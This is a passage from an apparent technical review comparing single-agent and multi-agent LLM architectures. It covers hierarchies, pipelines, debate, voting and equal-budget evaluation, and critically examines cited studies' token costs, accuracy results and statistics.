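The last row of the table measures variance between runs, which depends partly on the success rate because a system that succeeds about half the time has the most room to vary. If each run succeeded independently at the system's overall rate, the three systems would have had consistent outcomes on about 16, 24 and 8 problems. The hierarchy's low consistency is therefore not evidence of instability beyond what its low success rate would produce.

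### The supervisor as a bottleneck

One problem was to decide whether a string can be made by interleaving two others while keeping the letters of each in order. "abcdef" counts as an interleaving of "abc" and "def", even though one follows the other. The analyst worked this out correctly, but the supervisor didn't pass the reasoning to the writer, which kept writing tests that expected the answer "false". When those tests failed, the supervisor went back to the analyst, three times in all, and got essentially the same analysis. The run used 43,957 tokens, while the pipeline passed on its first attempt with 7,733. The hierarchy failed this problem in all three runs.

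Agha and Miqdad call this a supervisor information bottleneck. Their abstract links it to all of the hierarchy's failing tasks, but they read only 22 of its traces closely and found the bottleneck in ten. The hierarchy's 41 failures also included 11 in which the supervisor's internal instructions ended up in the test file and 12 in which the file had syntax errors. Better output checks might have prevented both faults. If all 23 of those runs had succeeded and nothing else had changed, the hierarchy's success rate would have been 80 per cent, still just below the single agent's.

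The experiment used one model, since superseded, and one benchmark. The benchmark's problems and solutions are widely available online, so they may have been in the model's training data. Agha and Miqdad left all the prompts untuned to keep the comparison fair, but this may have favoured the simpler systems, because a supervisor depends more on instructions about what to pass on. Telling the supervisor to forward the analyst's full report to the writer might have fixed the interleaving problem.

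LangChain's *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures* (Fu-Hinthorn, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 100 customer-service tasks, with tools and instructions from unrelated fields added as distractions. In the company's supervisor package, only the supervisor could reply to the customer, and it sometimes paraphrased a worker's answer incorrectly. Fu-Hinthorn let the supervisor forward answers unchanged and removed its routing messages from the workers' context. These changes, along with experiments on how to name the delegation tool, raised performance by nearly 50 per cent while keeping the same supervisor-worker structure.

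The improved supervisor still used more tokens and scored slightly lower than a handoff system, in which the specialists replied to the customer directly. The single agent scored slightly better than both with one unrelated field, but its score fell sharply with two or more. Each task needed only one specialist, so the experiment required very little coordination and tested how well the systems ignored irrelevant context.

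### Separating a pattern from its software

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, measured how much time frameworks add. They sent the question "What is 2+2?" to GPT-4o-mini 50 times through each framework and compared the time with that of a direct call to the model. The median time ranged from 1.1 to 62 times that of the direct call.

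Concordia, a framework for social simulations, was the slowest. Its agents act only through a shared environment, where a language model serving as "game master" interprets each action and describes the result. To test whether this pattern is inherently slow, the researchers built a minimal version in which ordinary code updates the environment.

| System | Median time | Time outside model calls | Model calls |
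|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 495 ms | – | 1 |
| Minimal shared environment | 522 ms | 14 ms | 1 |
| LangGraph | 548 ms | 2 ms | 1 |
| CrewAI | 741 ms | 17 ms | 1 |
| Agno | 902 ms | 365 ms | 1 |
| OpenAI's toolkit | 1,275 ms | 21 ms | 1 |
| Concordia | 30,564 ms | 28,643 ms | 3 |

The minimal version was almost as fast as a direct call, so the factor of 62 comes from Concordia's implementation. Some of the smaller differences may not come from the frameworks. For example, OpenAI's toolkit took 2.6 times as long as the direct call, but nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the model.

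The test is also weak evidence of how patterns compare, because Concordia was the only framework in the table that made more than one call. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to check that the multi-agent mechanism runs before comparing outcomes, since a system labeled multi-agent may in effect be a single agent.

In a trip-planning example, a planner agent and specialist agents for flights, hotels and the budget had to arrange four days in New York for $500. The LangGraph version followed a fixed order and made four model calls, with 138 input tokens in total. The CrewAI version let the planner delegate and made seven calls, with 2,677 input tokens. Delegation accounts for part of the difference, and the rest comes from tool handling. CrewAI called the model again after each tool result, while the LangGraph version ran its tools as ordinary program steps.

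Prompts can also create differences that look like effects of the pattern. Orogat and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini build data-analysis programs under various job titles, such as "data scientist" and "engineer". The titles made almost no difference, but detailed expert instructions raised F1 on a set of Yelp reviews from 42 to 96, even without a job title. When a team of specialised agents does well, the procedures in their prompts may therefore explain more of its success than the division into roles.

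CrewAI's planning feature, which asks the model for a plan in a strict format before it answers, shows a similar effect. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, fell from 80 to 48 per cent on a set of maths problems, and 49 per cent of its outputs broke the format. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 never broke the format, but they gained no accuracy from the plan and took several times as long. Format errors don't fully explain the drops in accuracy, because GPT-4.1 made none on grade-school maths and still fell from 94.2 to 80.7 per cent.

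### Changing only who can talk to whom

Orogat and colleagues came closest to isolating structure when they varied only the links between agents, in groups of four to 100. In one task, all the agents had to agree on a value. If $D$ is the number of links between the two agents that are furthest apart, the researchers allowed

$$T = 2D + 1$$

rounds of messages. In a chain of 16 agents, $D$ is 15, so the group had 31 rounds. When every agent can message every other, $D$ is 1 and the group has only three.

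Only the fully linked groups reached agreement consistently. They could also use fewer tokens despite having many more links. With 100 agents, the fully linked group used 2.6 million tokens in three rounds, while a hierarchy used 8.3 million in 15 rounds.

When 50 agents had to pair up, the hierarchy scored 0.80 and the fully linked group scored 0.24. But the hierarchy had 13 rounds and the fully linked group had three, so the extra rounds may explain the difference. Most of these configurations ran only once.

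### Why hierarchies do well in one study and badly in another

The supervisors in the two main experiments had very different jobs. The financial supervisor assigned fields that workers could mostly extract separately, and it used confidence scores to decide which ones to recheck. The average annual report had 187,340 tokens, more than some of the models could read in one call. The unit-test supervisor divided a problem that easily fits in one agent's context, and its writer needed the analyst's reasoning, so splitting the work offered little benefit and carried more risk.

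The baselines also differed. The financial hierarchy beat a pipeline and a parallel system, while the unit-test hierarchy lost to a single agent and a pipeline. Kim and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem by including a single agent on all six benchmarks.

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested one part of a hierarchy, the manager's power to send work back. Two teams with the same roles, models, tools and worker prompts wrote reports on 43 laptops. The manager could only comment in the flat team but could order up to two revisions in the hierarchical team.

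A panel of five language models rated the flat team's reports slightly more useful than the hierarchical team's (4.72 versus 4.62 out of 5). The hierarchical team also used 51.5 per cent more tokens. Its first drafts were statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's reports on measures of the text, but its final reports had 53 per cent more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The revisions therefore seem to have made the reports worse. Both teams were about equally accurate on the laptops' technical specifications, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate Agachan and colleagues' conclusion that authority helps when a manager can verify the work.

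The same structure can also suit one model and not another. *AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) tested six models on two office workflows. o3-mini completed 22.3 per cent of customer requests with an orchestrator and at most 2.0 per cent alone, but it did best alone on time-off requests. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. These models are old, and none was reliable. Even the best configuration had only a 6.3 per cent chance of completing a workflow correctly eight times in a row.

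Other comparisons are also mixed. *OrgAgent* (2026) found that a hierarchy generally beat both a single agent and a flat team on reasoning tasks, and always used fewer tokens than the flat team. *When Does Hierarchy Help?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a hierarchy made scheduling more efficient in a simulated factory, but decisions at different levels could conflict. A single central planner needed less communication but handled harder schedules poorly.

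Before choosing any of these structures, a developer can ask whether a capability needs its own agent. According to AWS's *AGENTPERF05-BP02 Implement optimized multi-agent collaboration models*, a tool call takes milliseconds, while delegating to a subagent starts a full reasoning loop.

### Patterns and performance

The table below combines these results with those for the individual patterns. **M** marks a measured result, **D** a result derived from the pattern's structure, and **A** an assertion by practitioners or other writers. Measured results apply to the tasks and models tested, and the result from the financial benchmark is weak evidence.

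The least evidence is on how easy it is to find faults, because none of these comparisons timed developers tracing errors. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) asserts that pipelines are often easier to evaluate, that hierarchies make responsibility easier to locate, and that peer-to-peer systems are harder to audit.

| Pattern | Accuracy | Tokens | Latency | Variance | Finding faults |
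|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | M: above a single agent on unit tests; usually no better than a single prompt on web projects | M: 1.2 times a single agent on unit tests | D: sum of all stages | M: consistent outcomes on 25 of 30 problems; single agent, 20 | A: easier, because stages have clear boundaries |
| Reflection | M: small or mixed effect without new information; large gains with good feedback | D: rises with every round | D: two more calls in sequence per round | M: slowest 1% of filings took over three times the median | D: saved drafts show when an error appeared |
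| Orchestrator and workers | M: far above or far below a single agent, depending on task and model | M: 4.6 times a single agent on unit tests | D: planning, slowest worker and merging, if workers run in parallel | M: consistent outcomes on 14 of 30 problems | A: easier, because responsibility is localised |
| Group chat | M: 11 of 12 tasks, against 9 for two agents, with GPT-4 | D: history read grows with the square of the number of turns | D: sum of all turns | No measurement | D: one transcript shows where an error first appeared |
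| Handoff | M: slightly above a supervisor on customer service | M: fewer than a supervisor | D: sum of all turns, without a manager's calls | D: higher if agents can pass a case back and forth | D: a log shows which agent had control |
| Voting | M: usually above one answer from the same model | D: one full answer per voter | D: slowest voter | D: lower than for one answer if voters are usually right and err independently | D: easy to compare answers, but shared errors stay hidden |
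| Debate | M: usually no better than voting | D: every round adds answers to write and read | D: slowest agent in each round, added up | D: higher than for voting if agents copy one another's errors | A: harder, because no agent is in charge |

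## Do added agents help when the budget is equal?

A team of five agents that debate for three rounds makes 15 model calls. If a researcher compares the team with a single call, any gain could come from the discussion or from the 14 extra calls. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate did better on average than a single answer but worse than a vote among the debaters' first answers.

An equal-budget comparison avoids this by letting the single model use as much of a resource as the team. But whether the team wins can depend on which resource is matched.

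### Six resources and four baselines

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi published PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) in November 2026 as a method for making such comparisons. It records six resources for each system:

- thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning towards an answer
- total tokens, both read and written
- money
- latency
- independent samples
- calls to outside tools and verifiers

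No experiment can equalise all six resources at once, so researchers have to declare which ones they will match before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick the resource that makes their system look best.

PACE also sorts baselines into four categories:

| Category | What the single model may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer once | Can't separate coordination from extra computation |
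| B | Answer several times and vote | Tokens, cost and time may still differ |
| C | Use the same amount of a named resource, or work under the same limit | Other resources may differ |
| D | Spend varying amounts, giving a curve of accuracy against cost | The curve covers only the resource measured |

When a team of agents and a single agent use different numbers of tokens, the comparison is conclusive only if the system that used fewer tokens scored higher. Suppose a team uses 10,000 tokens and scores 70 per cent. If a single agent scores 71 per cent with 8,000 tokens, the team has no advantage at its budget. If a single agent scores 68 per cent with 12,000 tokens, the team has an advantage over that baseline, although a better single-agent method might still beat it. If a single agent scores 68 per cent with 8,000 tokens, the result is inconclusive, because another 2,000 tokens might have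 closed the gap.

Under this rule, some comparisons don't require counting tokens. Choi and colleagues' vote needs only the first round of the debate, so it can't use more of any resource than the full debate. Its higher average score is therefore evidence against debate.

### Converting a debate into samples

To match total tokens, a researcher needs to know how many independent samples cost as much as one debate. Suppose a sample has a prompt of $c$ tokens and an answer of $\ell$ tokens. In a debate with $k$ agents and $T$ rounds, each of the $kT$ calls costs at least that much. From the second round on, each agent also reads the $k-1$ answers its peers gave in the previous round. The total is

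$$kT(c+\ell) + (T-1)\,k(k-1)\,\ell.$$

Dividing by the cost of one sample, and writing $r = \ell/(c+\ell)$ for the answer's share of that cost, gives the number of samples:

$$kT + (T-1)\,k(k-1)\,r.$$

With five agents, three rounds and $r = 0.5$, the debate's budget equals $15 + 2 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 35$ samples. A vote among five samples, the obvious baseline for five agents, would use a seventh of the debate's tokens. If every agent rereads every message from all earlier rounds, the debate's budget rises to 52.5 samples.

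The formula assumes that all answers are equally long. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a debate with five agents and three rounds used as many tokens as about 22 samples, so measuring token use is better than assuming a value for $r$.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also applied PACE to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. The multi-agent systems scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than sampled or resource-matched baselines.

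In 318 cases, a study compared the same multi-agent system with both a single answer from one model and a baseline that sampled several answers from that model. The multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 of these 53 wins over the single answer were larger than chance variation would explain, so the stronger baseline mostly removed wins that chance could explain.

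Multi-agent systems also averaged 3.2 points below the single answers. Extra computation can't explain a loss to a system that used less, so many of these designs must themselves have lowered the scores.

The audit can't show how often coordination helps in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search procedure, and six of the nine set out to test multi-agent systems sceptically. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Papers that introduce a method tend to report more favourable results. For example, one method in the audit beat the baselines in its own paper by 8.9 points but trailed by 2.4 points in a later audit.

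Results also varied considerably between studies. Under the audit's statistical model, if a single agent scores 70 per cent, a comparable team in a new study would average between about 58 and 73 per cent, so a modest gain would be consistent with the audit.

### Shared and split evidence

When all agents receive the same prompt, they can't give each other new evidence. Discussion may still help, because a model rarely works out everything that follows from its prompt on the first attempt. But more samples or longer reasoning might help just as much.

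Communication has a clearer purpose when each agent holds only part of the evidence. Suppose three agents each hold one random digit, 0 or 1, and must say whether the sum is odd. An agent can only guess until it knows all three digits.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested both situations with Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, every agent saw the full text of 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Debate scored 56.7 per cent using 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1 per cent using 13,982. The difference in scores could easily be due to chance. Taking a vote on the debaters' first answers would have used 78 per cent fewer tokens than the full debate and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. A mixture-of-agents system scored 7.2 points below voting when both used the same number of tokens.

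In the split-evidence task, five agents chose among four candidates. Each agent saw four shared criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate, and two of six private criteria, which favoured the right one. The group needed to pool the private criteria to find the right candidate. A placebo version of the debate replaced each peer's message with one from a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length.

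| Method | Accuracy on 200 questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | – |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote among 5 answers | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote among 30 answers | 1.0% | 23,002 |

Debate and voting both did worse than random guessing, though debate beat voting by 17 points with nearly the same token use. An equal-budget comparison alone would hide the poor performance of both and suggest that communication worked. Voting did worse than debate because most agents' evidence pointed to the wrong candidate, and adding voters only made a wrong majority more certain.

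The placebo messages probably did better because they broke up a false consensus. When all four peers named the same wrong candidate as an agent, that agent changed its answer 4.4 per cent of the time in the real debate and 63 per cent of the time in the placebo. This brought the group close to chance. The placebo isn't a perfect control, since it used 48 per cent more tokens and the same four candidates appeared in every question.

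The agents also shared too little information, with all five mentioning all their private criteria in only 6 per cent of the questions. In a smaller test, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 used 94 per cent of its text for private reasoning. It answered every question correctly when it had the full evidence, but none when the evidence was split.

Stronger models can do better, at least on easy problems. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-6 Astra agents combined two halves of an arithmetic problem in nearly every run when their prompt told them to check the shared store again. Still, if all the evidence fits into one prompt, a single agent is the obvious first thing to try.

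### The information argument for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer a single agent. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context, and $M$ the messages that agents write from that context. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of the full context could always write the messages itself and then decide as their recipient would, so it can't do worse than the recipient. In the newspaper example, the source contains the footnote but the message "11.8 per cent" doesn't.

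The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, but real models overlook information, especially in long or confusing prompts. If the agent is in effect working from a degraded version of $C$, well-chosen messages may give it more information than that version does. The inequality also applies only to a recipient that sees nothing but the messages. A debater that also receives the full question loses no information by reading its peers' answers.

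Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, and the systems had no tools. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens, which a team had to divide among its agents. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over two question sets and four models (Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
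|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent led at every limit except 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning. Its lead over debate shrank from 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens to 0.6 at 10,000. It stayed clearly ahead of the sequential team, in which a planner splits the question into steps for successive workers, and of the team whose workers solve separate subtasks in parallel.

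The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, are an exception to the averages on the harder question set, where debate beat the standard single agent by 3 to 5 points at every limit from 500 tokens up. Tran and Kiela nevertheless describe the single agent as statistically indistinguishable from the best system at all but the lowest limit.

The models could use fewer thinking tokens than the limits allowed. At a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed roughly 220 to 290 tokens of reasoning as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. Under PACE's rule, this strengthens the case against the sequential team, which lost despite apparently thinking more. A team's win under such limits would be weak evidence for coordination, because the extra thinking might explain it.

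To test the assumption about context, Tran and Kiela damaged the prompts given to Qwen3 30B. The single agent did better when they masked 30 per cent of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, but the sequential team did better at 70 per cent. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, and it had a small lead when they deleted 70 per cent of the tokens. The experiment supports the principle, but it does not show that the crossover is common in practice, because few real prompts are as corrupted as those in which the team won.

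This study also shows how much the audit's results depend on definitions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the sequential team as one agent refining its own work, although its workers pass messages to one another. He still kept it in the audit's multi-agent results. Excluding it changes the study's average from −0.7 to +0.2 points.

### A result in favour of mixture-of-agents

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, varied the numbers of samples, agents and rounds, and plotted accuracy against estimated computing time. One step-by-step answer scored 64.3 per cent. With up to about 20 times its computing time, the best version of each method scored:

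| Method | Best version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

All five models in the mixture were copies of Llama, so its lead can't come from combining different models. Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, while the mixture kept improving up to the largest size tested. Self-refinement did worse than a single answer.

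The leads of 1.3 and 2.7 points are small, given that each score has a margin of error of about three points. Wunderlich and colleagues don't report a paired test on the shared questions, which would be more precise. They also chose the best version of each method on the same questions they used to report its accuracy. This favours mixtures, which have two settings to try (models and layers), over self-consistency, which has one. The evidence is somewhat stronger than these three scores alone, because mixtures also did well in other sizes, on a second benchmark and with a smaller Llama model.

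They recommend self-consistency for budgets up to about three times the computing time of one answer, and a mixture with one more model than layers for larger budgets. They found that five times the computing time of one answer captured most of the gain. Switching to a better model helped more than any of the methods. No method raised Llama 3.1 8B above 53 per cent, well below the score of a single answer from the 70B model.

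### Why the unit can change the winner

Wunderlich and colleagues estimated computing time from the number of arithmetic operations and the time needed to move the model's weights out of memory. A model can process the tokens it reads in parallel, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. With their hardware and batch size, their formulas imply that a written token takes about 12.5 times as long as a read one. Reading other agents' answers therefore makes up a much smaller share of computing time than of tokens.

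The debate from the earlier example, with five agents, three rounds and prompts as long as the answers, shows the effect. The number of samples that would match it depends on the unit:

| What the comparison holds equal | Matching number of samples |
|---|---|
| Total tokens | 35 |
| Money, if written tokens cost five times as much as read ones | 22 |
| Computing time, with the 12.5-to-1 ratio | 18 |
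| Model calls | 15 |

If voting keeps improving as samples are added, the debate could beat a vote among 18 answers and lose to a vote among 35. Two papers could then correctly report opposite results, and each could call its comparison equal-budget. In Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, voting levelled off at about ten samples, so measuring the budget in a different unit might not have changed their ranking.

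The budget can also be measured as the user's waiting time. With enough machines, all 35 samples can run at once, while the debate needs three rounds in sequence. At equal waiting time, the single model could therefore take more samples or reason for longer. An orchestrator with parallel workers can instead shorten the wait while adding to the total work, so it could do better at equal waiting time even if a single agent produced the same quality with fewer tokens.

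### Equal calls and equal turns

Most of these tests used questions with short answers. For tasks that require many actions, counting model calls or turns can be simpler.

*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026) compared one agent with a team of planner, executor and critic. Every agent used Qwen2.5 7B and played the text-based household game from the Reflexion experiments. An automated search improved the prompts by trying variations and keeping those that worked, with a budget of about 2,500 calls for each system.

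The single agent's success rate rose from 65.7 to 75.4 per cent, and the team reached 76.9 per cent, a difference of two tasks out of 134. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 80 per cent of the time (p = 0.80).

The team and the single agent used equal numbers of calls only during the search for prompts. In the final test, the team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, so even a clear win for the team would not have shown that its structure helps when the budget is equal. Within the search budget, the team also played fewer practice games than the single agent, 64 compared with 132. When Dylan and colleagues gave the team as many practice games as the single agent, both scored 73.9 per cent.

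The search found no better prompts for the planner or the critic, so both kept their default instructions. The planner changed the executor's next action in 75 of 537 interventions and the critic in 66 of 163, but overall these changes didn't help much. On a simulated shopping task, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could be due to chance. A larger model might make better use of separate roles.

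*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on verified programming. Agents had to write programs and prove them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The single-agent method made 16 separate attempts of up to 32 turns each, for a maximum of 512 turns. The multi-agent method split each proof into parts and used up to 128 agents for eight turns each, for a maximum of 1,024. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

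| Model | Separate attempts by single agents | Team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |

The team lost with three of the four models even though its turn limit was twice as high. Its small lead with Gemini 3 Pro might come from those extra turns. Both methods could use the proof checker, as PACE recommends, so neither had an advantage in verification. Separate attempts worked so well because, with the checker, they needed only one correct proof among 16 attempts rather than a majority.

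### When a fixed budget could favour many agents

A developer with a fixed budget can use it to strengthen one agent or to add more agents. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out when adding agents should give better results on yes-or-no questions. In their main model, agents vote in groups of $b$, and each group passes its majority answer up to the next layer until one answer remains. The context window limits group size, messages lose some information, and similar agents make some of the same errors.

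They measure an agent's advantage over guessing as twice its accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 55 per cent gives an advantage of 0.10. While the advantage is small, each layer multiplies it by about

$$\alpha = \gamma\,\bigl(\rho + (1-\rho)\,g_b\bigr).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of the advantage that remains after a message, $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and $g_b$ is the gain from a vote among $b$ independent agents (1.5 for three agents and 1.875 for five).

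With five agents per group, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the multiplier $\alpha$ is 1.53, and one layer raises accuracy from 55 to about 57.7 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.86, and each layer lowers accuracy. Liu and colleagues proved that adding layers eventually reduces the system to guessing if $\alpha$ is at most 1, while accuracy settles at a level better than chance if $\alpha$ is above 1. The phase transition in their title refers to this sudden change at $\alpha = 1$.

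Beating a single agent is harder, because that agent also improves with a larger budget. Suppose its advantage grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power $\beta$. The tree's advantage grows with the number of agents raised to the power

$$s = \frac{\log \alpha}{\log b}.$$

Many agents outperform a single agent only if $s > \beta$ and the budget is large enough to cover their messages. In the first example $s$ is about 0.26, so the tree could eventually beat a single agent with $\beta = 0.2$ but not one with $\beta = 0.3$. The gain also has to come before the tree's accuracy levels off. For trees of this kind, $s$ cannot exceed one half.

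Liu and colleagues checked the theory only in simulations that share its assumptions. They didn't measure $\beta$, $\gamma$ or $\rho$ for real language models, and their agents pass on votes without reasons. The limit on group size matters only if a model has to read the messages. Ordinary software can count any number of yes-or-no votes in one step, and the gain from such a vote grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters, which already equals the best possible $s$. A tree therefore offers little advantage over a plain vote on the questions the theory covers. The theory's constraints matter more for reports and other outputs that software can't count, but its formulas don't extend to those.

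## Which tasks and models gain from added agents

Most equal-budget tests used only one or two sets of questions, too few to show how the effect of adding agents varies from task to task. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers six benchmarks and 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an architecture and a benchmark (an early version of the preprint covered 180). The paper's main practical result is a rule of thumb that extra agents are unlikely to help once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

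### One agent against four kinds of team

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each ran alone and in independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams, usually of three agents plus an orchestrator if the design had one. Prompts and tools stayed the same.

The budgets were less equal than Kim and colleagues suggest. They say they matched the maximum number of iterations, but the settings they list allow a single agent 10 iterations and the workers in a centralized team up to 45 (three workers, three iterations each, five rounds). They also say they matched reasoning tokens, but their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. Under PACE's rule, the teams' losses are therefore better evidence than their gains.

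The table shows the best and worst team on each benchmark, averaged over models. The changes are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web search | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
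| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |

Relative changes can look larger than the absolute changes behind them. The 9.2 per cent gain in web search is only 2.9 percentage points, while the 80.8 per cent gain in finance is 28 points. The average change over all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team was −0.3 per cent.

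### Why crafting suffers and finance gains

A single agent takes three turns to craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft. It looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite into the crafting grid and crafts the item. In Kim and colleagues' example of a centralized team, one agent researches the recipe, a second checks an inventory that every agent can already see, and a third does the crafting. The first two agents add messages but almost no information, and each crafting step depends on the state left by the previous one.

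On a finance task, a single agent searched for news of a merger, looked briefly at regulatory filings, and then spent several more turns on a search that stayed too narrow. The multi-agent team divided the work into three parts that hardly depend on one another. One agent covered news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

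The traces make the two results plausible, but they don't show that coordination produced the whole gain in finance. The independent team, whose agents never communicate, gained about 20 of the 28 points, so more searching probably explains much of the improvement. A single agent allowed more than 10 iterations might have achieved some of it too, but the experiment included neither such an agent nor a vote among several single-agent runs.

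Kim and colleagues also tried to summarise each benchmark in a "domain complexity" score, but it doesn't separate the two cases, since Finance Agent scores 0.407 and PlanCraft 0.419. The score also depends partly on how much teams had lost on each benchmark, so it can't independently predict those losses. Whether the work splits into separate parts seems more informative, although a developer has to judge that without a formula.

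### Where the 45 per cent comes from

The rule comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the success rates of all 260 configurations. Two of its terms describe the effect of adding agents. Let $z$ be the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect of more agents is then proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,z,$$

which reaches zero at $z \approx 0.17$. Below that point more agents help, and above it they hurt. Kim and colleagues convert this value to a score of about 45 per cent.

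The first coefficient is too uncertain to support a precise threshold. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero (p = 0.487). Across that interval, the formula puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The formula also holds overhead, efficiency and the other coordination measures fixed, although all of them change when a developer replaces one agent with a team. The conversion to a percentage also looks slightly off, because the threshold should lie a little above the average single-agent score, which was about 46 per cent.

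The claim that gains shrink as the single agent improves rests on the second coefficient, −0.236. It is significant in the basic analysis (p = 0.004), but the p-value rises to 0.105 once Kim and colleagues account for the similarity between configurations on the same benchmark. They call capability saturation their most robust finding because another coefficient, for the single agent's score alone, remains significant after the same correction. That coefficient is positive, which shows that teams tend to do well where single agents do well, not that gains shrink.

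The coordination measures add little to the predictions. An equation with only model intelligence, number of tools and number of agents has a cross-validated R² of 0.360, meaning that it explains 36 per cent of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. The full equation, with 16 more parameters, reaches 0.373. That gain of 0.013 is small compared with the spread of 0.170 between the parts of the data used for testing. On AIC, which penalises extra parameters and for which lower is better, the full equation does worst of the four versions, though the paper describes its value as the best. The small gain is less surprising given that each coordination measure has only one value per architecture, the same on every benchmark, and so adds little information beyond the architecture's name.

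### Fifteen correct predictions out of sixteen

The threshold may work even if its derivation is shaky. Kim and colleagues report that it correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 15 of 16 validation configurations, each of which paired a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65 per cent alone and 70 per cent in a decentralized team.

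The test compares the single agent with whichever of the four teams scored best. If all five systems were equally good, one of the teams would come first about four times in five, ignoring ties, so the rule's nine correct predictions of a gain are weak evidence. Its predictions above the threshold are much stronger evidence, because the best team lost in six of seven pairs even though picking the best of four favours the teams.

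A developer has to choose a type of team before seeing the results, so it matters how consistently each type beats a single agent. In the nine pairs where the single agent scored below 45 per cent, the centralized team beat it in five, tied in two and lost in two. The independent team, whose agents didn't communicate, won eight and tied one. Its gains were the most consistent in these pairs, which suggests that extra attempts mattered more than coordination on these benchmarks.

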